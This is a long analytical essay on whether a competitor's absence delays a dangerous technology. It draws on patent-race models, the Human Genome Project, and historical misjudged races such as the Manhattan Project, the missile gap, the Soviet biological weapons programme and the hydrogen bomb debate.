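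One can calculate the size of these responses from Vickers's equations for the two models. Suppose four equal firms have a combined hazard rate of 0.5 a year, they do not discount future money, and each firm's research cost rises with the square of its hazard rate. Removing one firm would cause an expected delay of 0.67 years if the other three kept their rates unchanged. In Loury's model, they each raise their rates by 9 per cent, which shortens the delay to 0.45 years. In Lee and Wilde's model, they each cut their rates by 7 per cent, which lengthens it to 0.86 years. The response changes the delay by about a third in either direction, but the technology still comes later in both models.

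Vickers found it hard to choose between the two models because a real project usually pays for its buildings and equipment at the start and for its staff month by month. When Vickers combined both kinds of cost in one model, each firm's spending could either rise or fall as the number of rivals grew. The kind of absence also matters. In Loury's model, firms commit all their money on the first day, so they can respond to a competitor that never entered, but not to one that gives up halfway.

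In Loury's model, firms invest more after a competitor leaves only if at least two remain. A single remaining firm has nobody to beat, so it may slow down. Suppose two equal firms have a combined rate of 0.5 a year and discount the future at 5 per cent. Under the same assumption about costs, if one had never entered, the other's rate would be about a fifth lower, and the expected delay would be 3 years instead of the 2 years if its effort had stayed the same. Dangerous technologies often have only two or three serious competitors, so this case matters more for them than for most patents.

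So far we have assumed that nobody replaces the competitor that leaves. If anyone can enter, firms in Loury's model keep joining until the expected profit is gone. When one leaves, entry becomes profitable again and another takes its place, so the absence delay is close to zero. The builder's claim is strongest in this case, but this case requires somebody with enough money and skill to be ready to enter.

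### When absence would bring the date forward

A leader's absence can also make a technology arrive sooner, but only if the others gain more than the leader contributed. To see this, let q be the fraction of the leader's hazard rate that the others make up once it is gone. The expected absence delay becomes:

s(1 − q)/((1 − s(1 − q))Λ)

With fixed effort, q is 0 and the formula is the same as before. In the four-firm example, q is about 0.27 in Loury's model and −0.2 in Lee and Wilde's. If a new entrant fully replaces the leader, q is 1 and there is no delay. The technology arrives earlier only if q is greater than 1. With the earlier figures and a q of 1.5, it would arrive nearly three months earlier.

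One way for this to happen is that a leader discourages everybody else. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms whose chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with experience. Either firm could expect a profit if it worked alone, but both would expect a loss if both worked until the end. If one starts slightly earlier and both carry on, the early starter is the first to reach the point where it no longer expects a loss, even with a rival. From then on it will certainly stay, so the other firm will have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the later one gives up immediately, even if the head start is tiny and it would have had almost as good a chance of winning.

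Without the leader, the discouraged firm would have run the same programme slightly later. The absence delay is therefore only the leader's head start, perhaps a few weeks. But removing the leader still does not bring the date forward in this model, because both firms work at the same fixed pace.

Removing a trailing competitor may not change the date if the leader has already scared it off and slowed down. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, showed that the winner of a race often behaves exactly as if it were the only competitor. In their later model, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them closes, so a leader with a comfortable gap can slow down.

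Suppose a leader is two steps from the finish and takes three years over each step when unthreatened. Two followers are each four steps away and could complete a step a year if they raced each other. They don't race because the leader would speed up as soon as they did. Without the leader, they would race and finish in four years instead of six, so the absence delay is minus two years. This requires a leader that could outrun its rivals if challenged but would otherwise take longer to finish than they would if they raced.

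An established monopolist may fit this description. Vickers analyses a race in which one firm mainly wants to stop a challenger from winning, and finds that this aim gives it an advantage. Such a firm may not want to use the invention once it has it. Without the monopolist, the challenger might have brought the product to market years earlier.

Discouragement is less likely to matter in large secret projects. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a follower stays in the race if it has some prospect of overtaking, for instance by completing a preliminary invention first. It may also stay in if it sees the leader's progress only after a delay, because it can then catch up before the leader responds. The discouragement returns as that delay shrinks to zero. A government has less reason to give up if it does not know how far ahead its rival is. It also has more reason to continue than a follower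 in these models, where the loser gets nothing, because the second country to build a weapon still has the weapon.

Competitors also contribute less to each other's progress when they keep their work secret. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, modelled firms that can disclose or conceal their intermediate breakthroughs. If the reward for winning is too large, firms may conceal them, which slows innovation overall. Removing a secretive competitor therefore takes away little except the chance that it would have succeeded itself.

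A leader can also hold its followers back by patenting what they need or employing the few people who know how to do the work. If those people move to rival teams and do equally well there, q is 1. It can exceed 1 if a rival lacked only one specialist, whom the leader had hired but was not using well. This can also happen in a secret project if the specialist is free to move and willing to work for the rival. Patents matter less in secret projects, since a foreign government can ignore them.

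Removing a competitor can also change how far the others go. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology at the same fixed speed, at the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. Each firm chooses when to stop for good. If each can immediately see the other stop, the technology goes at least as far as a lone firm would take it. Removing one firm then doesn't change the date of anything a lone firm would have built. But two competing firms may also reach more dangerous capabilities that a lone firm never would, and for those the absence delay is infinite.

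That result applies to a rival that never existed. If a rival quits halfway, the technology it has already built remains, and under Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions this gives the other firm at least as much reason to continue as it would have had alone. The other firm also has to find out that its rival has quit, and when such news travels very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops. A government that quietly abandons a secret programme may therefore have no effect on a rival government for years.

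### When eminent scientists die

Deaths are useful for testing these ideas because they remove a competitor for reasons that usually have little to do with the state of the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) started with 12,935 leading American life scientists and identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. The economists took each paper from the scientist's final five years on which he or she was the last-named author. In this field, that is usually the head of the laboratory. They then used a medical database to collect the papers closest in content to each one, which gave them 3,076 narrow subfields.

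They compared these with 31,142 subfields around similar papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. The papers in each comparison had appeared in the same journal in the same year, with similar numbers of authors and citations. Publication followed a similar path in both groups until the deaths, so the deaths probably caused the later differences.

After a death, papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6 per cent. Since co-authors had produced only about 11 per cent of the papers, the overall effect was a rise of 5.2 per cent, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The outsiders' gains grew over time and offset the co-authors' losses within five years. Research grants from the US National Institutes of Health followed a similar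 pattern.

The outsiders' additional papers were also unusually good, judging by citations. Their output of papers in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by 38 per cent, while that of little-cited papers hardly changed. Many of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's main topics but drew on different earlier research and often did not cite the dead scientist.

This looks like the discouragement in the race models. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used control over grants or journals to keep others out, and fewer than 1 per cent of those who died sat on a committee reviewing grant applications. Outsiders seem not to have wanted to challenge a leading figure. Fewer of them entered when the scientist's close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals.

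These fields may not have produced more papers overall after losing their leading scientists, because Azoulay and colleagues left the scientists' own papers out of the counts so that a death would not automatically lower them. Taking the 5.2 per cent rise at face value, the total would still have fallen if the scientist had been writing more than about one in twenty of the subfield's papers. The study shows that others made up some of the loss, but not that q, as defined earlier, was above 1. Paper counts also don't show when any particular discovery was made. More papers in a new direction could mean that a result on the old path arrived later or not at all.

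Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to "big science", in which a few large teams make up the whole field. American medical schools alone employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so many people could move into a vacant area, and they needed a grant rather than an industrial plant. Outsiders may not know that a secret weapons project has a vacancy. The losses among co-authors are probably more relevant to such a project, because most of the people who can work on it are already inside. If its central scientist dies, the colleagues may get less done while nobody from outside takes over.

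### The race for the human genome

The effort to read the human genome, which was closer in scale to a large government project, shows a competitor speeding up its rival. The public Human Genome Project planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998, the geneticist Craig Venter and commercial partners announced a private venture, later called Celera, that would produce a version four years earlier. Scientists on the public side insisted that the venture was not really a challenge to them. But *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*, an article in The Scientist, reported that the project's leaders then announced their own "working draft" for the end of 2001, about the same time as Celera's.

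Under the new plan, NHGRI, the US institute that helped lead the public project, expected to have at least 90 per cent of the genome covered in 2001 and a finished sequence in 2003. Russo's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* reports that the project then brought the draft forward again, from December 2001 to spring 2000. The project produced the rough draft in June 2000 and was completed in April 2003, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*.

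People disagree about how much of this was due to Celera. Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule* reported at the time that when the project moved the draft up to spring 2000, its leaders credited the efficiency and accuracy of sequencing in the last year of a pilot phase, while some researchers credited the race. According to YourGenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*, some people think Celera's entry made the public project finish two years early, and others think it would have finished early anyway.

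The timing suggests that Celera influenced the public project, especially since the project's first new target for a draft nearly matched the company's own. The project's leaders also had an obvious reason not to say that a company had made them hurry. But the old deadline of 2005 is a poor guide to what would have happened without Celera, because the project had already revised its first five-year plan in 1993 after progressing faster than expected. Celera's absence would probably have delayed the finished sequence beyond 2003, but by less than the two years that the old deadline implies.

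The two sides published their drafts in the same month, February 2001, so there was almost no observed gap. If Celera sped up the public project, the company's absence would still have delayed the first draft. Critics argued that Celera could not have sequenced the genome in three years without the public project's freely available data. If they were right, removing the public project would have delayed Celera too.

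Neither side dropped out of the genome race, though a patent-race model might have predicted that one would. The public project had no profit to lose, and it had a reason to keep going even if Celera finished first, since it was making its sequences freely available and the company was not. Governments competing over a weapon may behave similarly, because they too care who controls the result. But Celera publicly announced its target date, and the public project could plan around it. Competitors in a secret race have to guess at each other's pace, so a rival's entry may speed them up late or not at all.

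### How Celera's rights affected later research

Celera also hindered some of the work that followed. According to *Heidi Williams* (2011), a post on the law blog Written Description, the company used contracts rather than gene patents to restrict redistribution of its data and require licences for commercial use. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it, which took up to two years.

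NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* explains that the public project and Celera sequenced genes in different ways, so some genes were first available from the company and others from the public project. The economist Heidi Williams compared the two sets of genes in *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (2012) and found that Celera's rights reduced later scientific research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent.

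A single competitor can speed up one capability and delay others. Celera probably helped the genome arrive sooner, but some medical tests based on genes Celera sequenced may have arrived later because those genes were not public from the start. Anyone estimating the delay from a competitor's absence has to say which capability they mean.

Williams's figure compares genes under Celera's restrictions with genes that were free to use, so it does not estimate what would have happened without Celera. If the company had never existed, researchers would have faced no restrictions, but they might have waited longer for the sequences. The restrictions could have prevented more or less research than earlier access made possible.

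The finding applies only partly to secret projects. Celera's customers could buy access, and everyone else waited at most two years. A government can classify a result for decades, which should do more to hold back later work by anyone who would otherwise have learned of it. But classification makes no difference to a foreign rival that was never going to see the result. That rival still has to do the work itself, which will take about as long as if the leader had never started.

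## Whether the rival is really racing

The race models treat each team's chance of success as known, but in a secret race outsiders have to guess it. If a builder believes a rival is close behind but the rival has given up, the builder's absence would delay the technology much longer than the builder thinks.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that scientists and officials have more than once wrongly believed they were racing a rival. Belfield's two main examples are the American atomic bomb, which many of its makers built because they feared a German one, and the American missile build-up after 1957. A third example is the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s. Historians can now compare what the builders believed with what their rivals were doing.

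### The fear of a German atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea quiet because of its military uses. In December 1938, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, which made a chain reaction look much more practical. In August 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a chain reaction could lead to extremely powerful bombs. They pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

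They were right to be suspicious. The philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that German officials had held a secret meeting on fission that April, and the war office started a project immediately afterwards. By July 1940, German physicists had worked out that a bomb could use plutonium, an element that reactors make from uranium. In April 1942, their experimental reactor produced more neutrons than they put in, three months before the Americans' did.

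The British had less evidence and relied more on reasoning. In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote the memorandum that started the British programme. Frisch later explained that the idea was fairly obvious, so some German had very probably had it too. In its July 1941 report, the government's MAUD committee noted Germany's efforts to obtain heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor, and added that any capable physicist would be likely to think of the British approach.

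Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. The British approach to the bomb was to use fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions easily. Ord finds that the Germans apparently never considered it. The Americans overlooked it for two years, until the British told them. Of the other powers working on a bomb, only the Soviet Union definitely found it unaided.

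In June 1942, Germany decided against an industrial effort to build an atomic bomb. Its physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the labour and raw materials. Belfield adds that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, could not guarantee that a chain reaction would stay under control. This risk was probably a minor reason for the decision, because in Speer's account Hitler disliked the idea of a runaway reaction but did not expect one in his lifetime.

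The German forecast was quite accurate. The United States committed fully to the bomb in September 1942 and needed three years to build it. It spent about $15 million before that commitment and about $1.8 billion after it, so more than 99 per cent of the spending came after Germany had decided not to compete.

The Americans did not know this, partly because they had hardly looked. Ord finds it surprising that neither they nor the British seem to have done much spying on the German programme, although fear of it was a main reason for their own. Because they knew so little, American scientists also began to worry in late 1942 that Germany might have had a working reactor for years and could use its radioactive products to poison Allied food. By mid-1943, some of them were studying how to make such poisons themselves. They stopped when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to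 try it.

After the Normandy landings, an American intelligence team called the Alsos mission followed the armies to look for the German project. In November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left behind in Strasbourg, and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The last German reactor came close to a self-sustaining reaction in early 1945 but never achieved it.

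That summer, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. When news of Hiroshima arrived on 6 August, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. That evening he explained to Hahn why he thought a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Heisenberg also said that in early 1942 the physicists would not have dared to ask their government for 120,000 workers.

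Weizsäcker suggested that the German scientists had failed to build a bomb because they had not wanted to succeed, but Hahn did not believe this. The prisoners had good reason to prepare a respectable story, so the Farm Hall transcripts are weak evidence about their motives. The transcripts are better evidence of what the scientists didn't know, since Heisenberg had nothing to gain by getting the physics wrong in front of colleagues.

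The danger may still have been real at the start. Ord considers a German bomb a serious threat even in hindsight, because Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But Germany was short of scientists, since half the German nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933 had emigrated. It also mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons, which left it dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

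### Rotblat's resignation

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team. In a 1985 article, part of which Miller (2005) reproduces in *Leaving Manhatten Project*, Rotblat explained that he had joined so that the Allies could threaten to retaliate if Germany used a bomb. According to his recollections in *Joseph Rotblat*, he came to doubt that this reason justified his presence but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that they had abandoned their bomb project long before, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

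Rotblat was the only scientist to resign for this reason, though many others had given the German threat as their main motive. According to *Rotblat Account*, the most common reason they gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

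Secrecy made it harder for anyone else to leave as Rotblat did. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a dossier accusing him of spying. Rotblat showed that it was worthless, but the chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Belfield quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, as saying that the authorities threatened to deport Rotblat, but Rotblat's account mentions no such threat.

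By then, the project no longer depended on the fear that had started it. In March 1944, Rotblat had heard its military head, General Leslie Groves, say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. One reader told Belfield that people heavily invested in a project tend to continue even after the race turns out not to be real, and Belfield agreed that stopping is probably harder than not starting. Someone who joins a project only because of a rival should therefore not count on it ending when the rival drops out.

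### When the bomb would have come otherwise

Suppose the United States had kept its small uranium committee but never launched the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, followed by Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Without the Manhattan Project, the first bomb would almost certainly have been delayed by more than four years, because in reality all four countries knew from August 1945 that a bomb would work.

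Belfield suggests that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, so without it the first bomb would have come in the mid-1950s. This assumes that the United States would have struggled to justify such spending in peacetime, and that the Soviet Union needed what its spies learned from the project to build a bomb by 1949. Belfield leaves Britain out of the estimate.

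Historians of the Soviet programme give earlier dates. David Holloway thought that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Richard Rhodes estimates that spying saved it two years, mainly because it learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of from the official American account of the project in August 1945. Both historians imagine a world without the spies but with the Manhattan Project. Without the project, there would have been no official account to read, and Stalin would not have had Hiroshima as a reason to pay for a much larger programme. In 1943, the Soviet effort had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

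Without an American project, Britain might have built the first atomic bomb, but it seems unlikely to have done so much before 1952, when it built its own. British scientists led the field in 1941 and would have continued on their own. But the MAUD committee estimated that a plant would cost $20 million, and the American uranium plants cost more than forty times that. Ord thinks Britain lacked the industry to build a bomb during the war. The 1952 bomb also drew on what British scientists had learned at Los Alamos.

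Much depends on what a government would have paid in peacetime. The American programme cost about 0.75 per cent of one year's GDP in total, and 0.4 per cent in 1944 alone. But it pursued both a uranium and a plutonium bomb, and the uranium bomb cost about three times as much as the plutonium one. A plutonium bomb alone would have cost roughly a quarter of the total, or about 0.04 per cent of GDP a year if spread over five years. After the war, small teams got centrifuges to work that separated uranium about fifty times as efficiently as the wartime methods. A peacetime programme could therefore have been far cheaper, but no government could have been sure of that beforehand, or even that a bomb would work.

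*Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, a blog essay, predicts that the bomb would have come several years later, and then in several countries at about the same time. That is plausible, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all had scientists who understood the problem. One actor's absence would more likely have delayed the bomb by six to ten years than by the four years of the observed gap. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail. Someone else would still have built the bomb eventually, but probably not Germany, and probably not during the war.

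### The missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. American intelligence agencies quickly produced a special estimate, which the CIA (1975) later treated as the beginning of the "missile gap" controversy. The agencies judged that the Soviet test programme had extremely high priority and might even be a crash effort. In November, a government panel reported that the Soviets were pulling ahead.

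Ellsberg was then an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He recalled that in 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. The fear was of a surprise attack. One *National Intelligence Estimate* that the US State Department has published considered three possible Soviet missile programmes. Under either of the two larger ones, the Soviets could have severely damaged most American bomber bases in a first salvo by the end of 1961.

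Satellite photographs and other new intelligence led the agencies to cut their figures sharply in September 1961. Their revised *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), also from the US State Department, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, arguing for about 50. A predecessor, Major General James Walsh, had made a far higher forecast in November 1959, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

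| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force intelligence, November 1959 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | no figure | 75–125 |

The joint estimate held up well. A later assessment in the US State Department collection gives 105 to 120 operational launchers in October 1963. Belfield, following Ellsberg, says the Soviets had exactly four ICBMs in 1961, when the United States had about forty. The agencies were less certain but allowed that the number might be only a few. On any of these figures, the United States was ahead.

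The Soviets were still pursuing missiles, though. The agencies concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs while urgently developing a better one. The Soviets had also built some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly within reach of Europe. Ellsberg took the small ICBM force as evidence that the Soviets were not bent on world conquest, since they had passed up their one chance to disarm the United States. The agencies' technical explanation is at least as good, and it fits the later build-up better.

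Several things kept the mistake going. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower had contrary evidence from spy planes but would not reveal it. The Air Force stood to gain money from a larger threat, and officials sidelined dissenting views from the Army and Navy. During the 1960 election campaign, newspapers credited the Soviets with hundreds of launchers, as an intelligence official recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. John F. Kennedy made the gap a campaign issue. In 1961 a Soviet officer, Oleg Penkovsky, supplied evidence of Soviet difficulties. According to Weapons and Warfare, analysts did not immediately change their estimates because the evidence clashed with what they expected and they were not yet sure they could trust him.

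Belfield thinks the scare brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by around five years. This claim is more convincing for the stockpiles than for the missile. The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM before the scare began, and the United States had attempted a test launch in June 1957. The scare helped justify a large American force, and the build-up continued after the estimates fell. By 1967, the United States had deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles.

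Belfield also suggests that the way the Americans revealed the truth made the arms race worse. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead. Nine days later the Soviets exploded the largest bomb ever tested. Khrushchev had announced that test four days before Gilpatric spoke, though Belfield describes it as part of the Soviets' immediate response to the speech. The speech more plausibly added to the tensions that led to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

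### Soviet biological weapons after the American renunciation

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* recounts that the Americans destroyed their stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Britain had proposed a treaty banning such weapons, and the Soviet Union opposed it at first but later helped to negotiate it. The Soviets signed the treaty in April 1972, just as they began a huge expansion of their own programme.

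Raymond Zilinskas tries to explain why in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). The old Soviet programme had stagnated by the late 1960s, and the military command reportedly considered closing it. Then Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, argued that genetic engineering could produce new weapons and that the Americans were likely to make them. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and according to former colleagues, Ovchinnikov cared little about weapons but knew that the leadership would sooner pay for them than for medicines.

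Ovchinnikov's main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told them the Americans had merely moved their work into companies and universities. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the military get money for the weapons it wanted. In 1970, an American army journal published an article about weapons that might affect only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would normally have meant official approval, and Soviet officers probably read it that way.

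American intelligence made the Soviet error more likely by running a deception campaign, partly through a double agent, which falsely implied that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, call this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Their book suggests that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same, the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports.

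It is much less clear that knowing the truth would have stopped the Soviet programme. Soviet intelligence chiefs probably saw reports showing that the American programme had ended. Some scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought the weapons were for use against China, which had fought border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969. American disarmament may even have made cheating more attractive, since a country that has given up a weapon is less likely to be ready for a new version of it. Russia still keeps the key documents secret, so nobody outside knows how much the false belief mattered.

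The Soviet response is evidence against expecting a rival to follow when a country gives up a weapon. Edelman and Miller (2022), in *Nuclear Weapons and Arms Control*, argue that American restraint in nuclear weapons does not bring restraint from rivals, and the Soviets secretly expanded their biological weapons programme after the United States publicly and completely renounced its own. The deception campaign makes this a poor test of an honest renunciation, but it does not justify expecting rivals to follow, because a government that gives up a weapon cannot assume that its rival will hear only the official message, or believe it. American restraint may still have had some effect, since the United States had said that biological weapons were of little military use. Zilinskas thinks this might have strengthened the Soviet officers who wanted to close their own programme, but they lost the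 argument.

### How common mistaken races are

In each of these cases, the feared rival had a programme at some point, so it is too strong to say that no race ever existed. Germany had a small bomb project, the Soviet Union was developing missiles, and the United States made biological weapons until 1969. The builders were mainly wrong about the scale and speed of the rival's work, or relied on outdated information.

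Belfield gives another example from the 1950s, when Americans estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers. The United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. The Soviets had about 30 of the bomber in question in 1956 and made only 93 in all. These could not reach the continental United States.

One reader objected that Belfield had concentrated on cases that fitted the argument. Belfield acknowledges that governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet atomic bomb to take about a decade, and it took four years. In the 1970s, American intelligence on Soviet biological weapons was meagre and often dubious, so the Americans failed to see the scale of a programme that was growing. The examples can't show how often fears of a race are mistaken, for the same reason that lists of multiple discoveries can't show how common such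 discoveries are. Belfield accepts this and describes the piece as a cautionary tale. Belfield also points out that armed services and weapons scientists have a financial reason to exaggerate threats, but nobody seems to have counted the cases.

Belfield advised people working on AI, who might one day support a crash programme out of fear of a Chinese one, to check first that China is really running one. Possible signs include leading researchers who stop publishing, large concentrations of computing power and changes in government spending. The first sign has worked before. In 1940, Soviet scientists inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists began to disappear from the journals.

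Better information can also speed up a race. Ord thinks that if the Americans had known more about the German project before 1942, they would probably have hurried. And if the Germans had known in 1942 how large the American project would soon become, they would very likely have expanded their own. It would have helped in 1942 if the Americans had learned that Germany had stopped, without Germany learning that the American project was continuing.

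### Whether it was reasonable to act on the fear

The decision to build an atomic bomb was reasonable in 1941 and 1942. The Allies knew that Germany had excellent physicists, an interest in uranium and a source of heavy water. Avoiding even a one in ten chance that Hitler would be the only leader with nuclear weapons was worth a great deal of money. Belfield says the scientists were arguably right given what they knew. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), which Belfield co-wrote, calls them surely right to support the project in 1942. Ord agrees that racing was reasonable, but notes that signs of the American work slightly sped up the German programme and so probably made a German bomb more likely.

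It was much less reasonable to spend $1.8 billion in response to a rival while making so little effort to find out what the rival was doing. By the end of 1944, the Alsos mission had shown that Germany would not get the bomb first, so scientists could not justify continuing in 1945 by saying that it would. There were other arguments, above all the war with Japan, but they had to be judged separately.

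American fears about missiles were also defensible in 1957, when the Soviets had just tested an ICBM and American intelligence had few ways to count Soviet missiles. The fears became harder to defend as reconnaissance photographs accumulated without showing the missiles. Most people in the public debate had never seen those photographs, so their mistake was more excusable than the same mistake by officials who had.

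The Soviet biological programme is the hardest to excuse, even if the officials behind it sincerely believed the Americans were cheating. Vaccines and other defences, which the treaty allowed, would have met that threat. The Allied scientists had at least wanted a bomb to threaten retaliation with. Such a threat works only if the other side knows about it, and once the Soviet Union had signed the treaty, it could not admit to having biological weapons, so they could not deter anyone.

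## What a first success teaches the others: the hydrogen bomb

The United States and the Soviet Union really did race to build the hydrogen bomb. Each began a high-priority programme in late 1949 or early 1950, and the Americans tested their first large hydrogen bomb three years before the Soviets tested theirs. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York asked what would have happened if the United States had held back, and gave dates for each step. Few counterfactuals about weapons are so precise, and his can be checked against evidence that came out later.

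According to *The Advisors* (Krepon, 2011), York was the first director of Livermore, a laboratory founded in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos in designing hydrogen bombs, and he later wanted all nuclear testing to end.

A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to make light atoms fuse, mainly those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more makes a bigger explosion, so physicists thought the only limit on the bomb's power was the difficulty of delivering it. They called it the Super and expected it to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

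### The advice against building, and the case for it

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, Edward Teller and other scientists called for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran American nuclear weapons work, consulted its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. The committee met that October and unanimously opposed an all-out effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

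The committee gave an imaginative and concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. It also supported other work on nuclear weapons, recommending more atomic bombs for battlefield use and further research on boosting, which uses a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient. It objected to the Super because any use of it would kill vast numbers of civilians.

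Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They answered the argument that the Russians might succeed by saying that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super. They also thought it far from certain that the Russians would have one within ten years. The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon, and expected that the United States could detect a test by any country that broke it.

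The argument about reprisals works even if the Soviets show no restraint. Oppenheimer later gave another reason, testifying that the committee had thought that if the United States did not develop the hydrogen bomb, the Soviets would be less likely to try, and less likely to succeed if they did.

According to York, supporters of the hydrogen bomb programme thought Soviet success was only a matter of time, so holding back would at best make the United States a second-class power. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said the country would be in an intolerable position if an enemy had the bomb and it did not. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, was unhappy about building it but thought the country should not intentionally lose an arms race. Krepon adds that President Truman could not be sure Stalin would hold back.

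Teller had made the argument more frankly in a 1945 letter to Fermi, which *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989) quotes. He wrote that if the bomb was possible, the Americans could not prevent it and could only "retard its completion by some years". He thought that knowing the full extent of the danger would put international control on a firmer basis. Teller thus admitted that holding back would delay the bomb, but he did not think the delay was worth having.

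Galison and Bernstein recount that Fermi opposed the Super on moral grounds in late 1945, urged work on it from 1947, and opposed it again in October 1949. Even then, unlike the committee's majority, he reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to develop it if the Soviets did.

### From Truman's decision to the Soviet superbomb

Truman ordered the programme to go ahead on 31 January 1950. Within months, calculations by Fermi and two mathematicians, Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett, showed that the existing design would probably fail. That design used an atomic bomb to heat part of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, in the hope that the burning would spread. Starting the reaction would take huge amounts of tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, and the fuel would then lose heat faster than the reaction produced it. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, point out that a reactor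 could make about 70 kilograms of plutonium in place of each kilogram of tritium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs.

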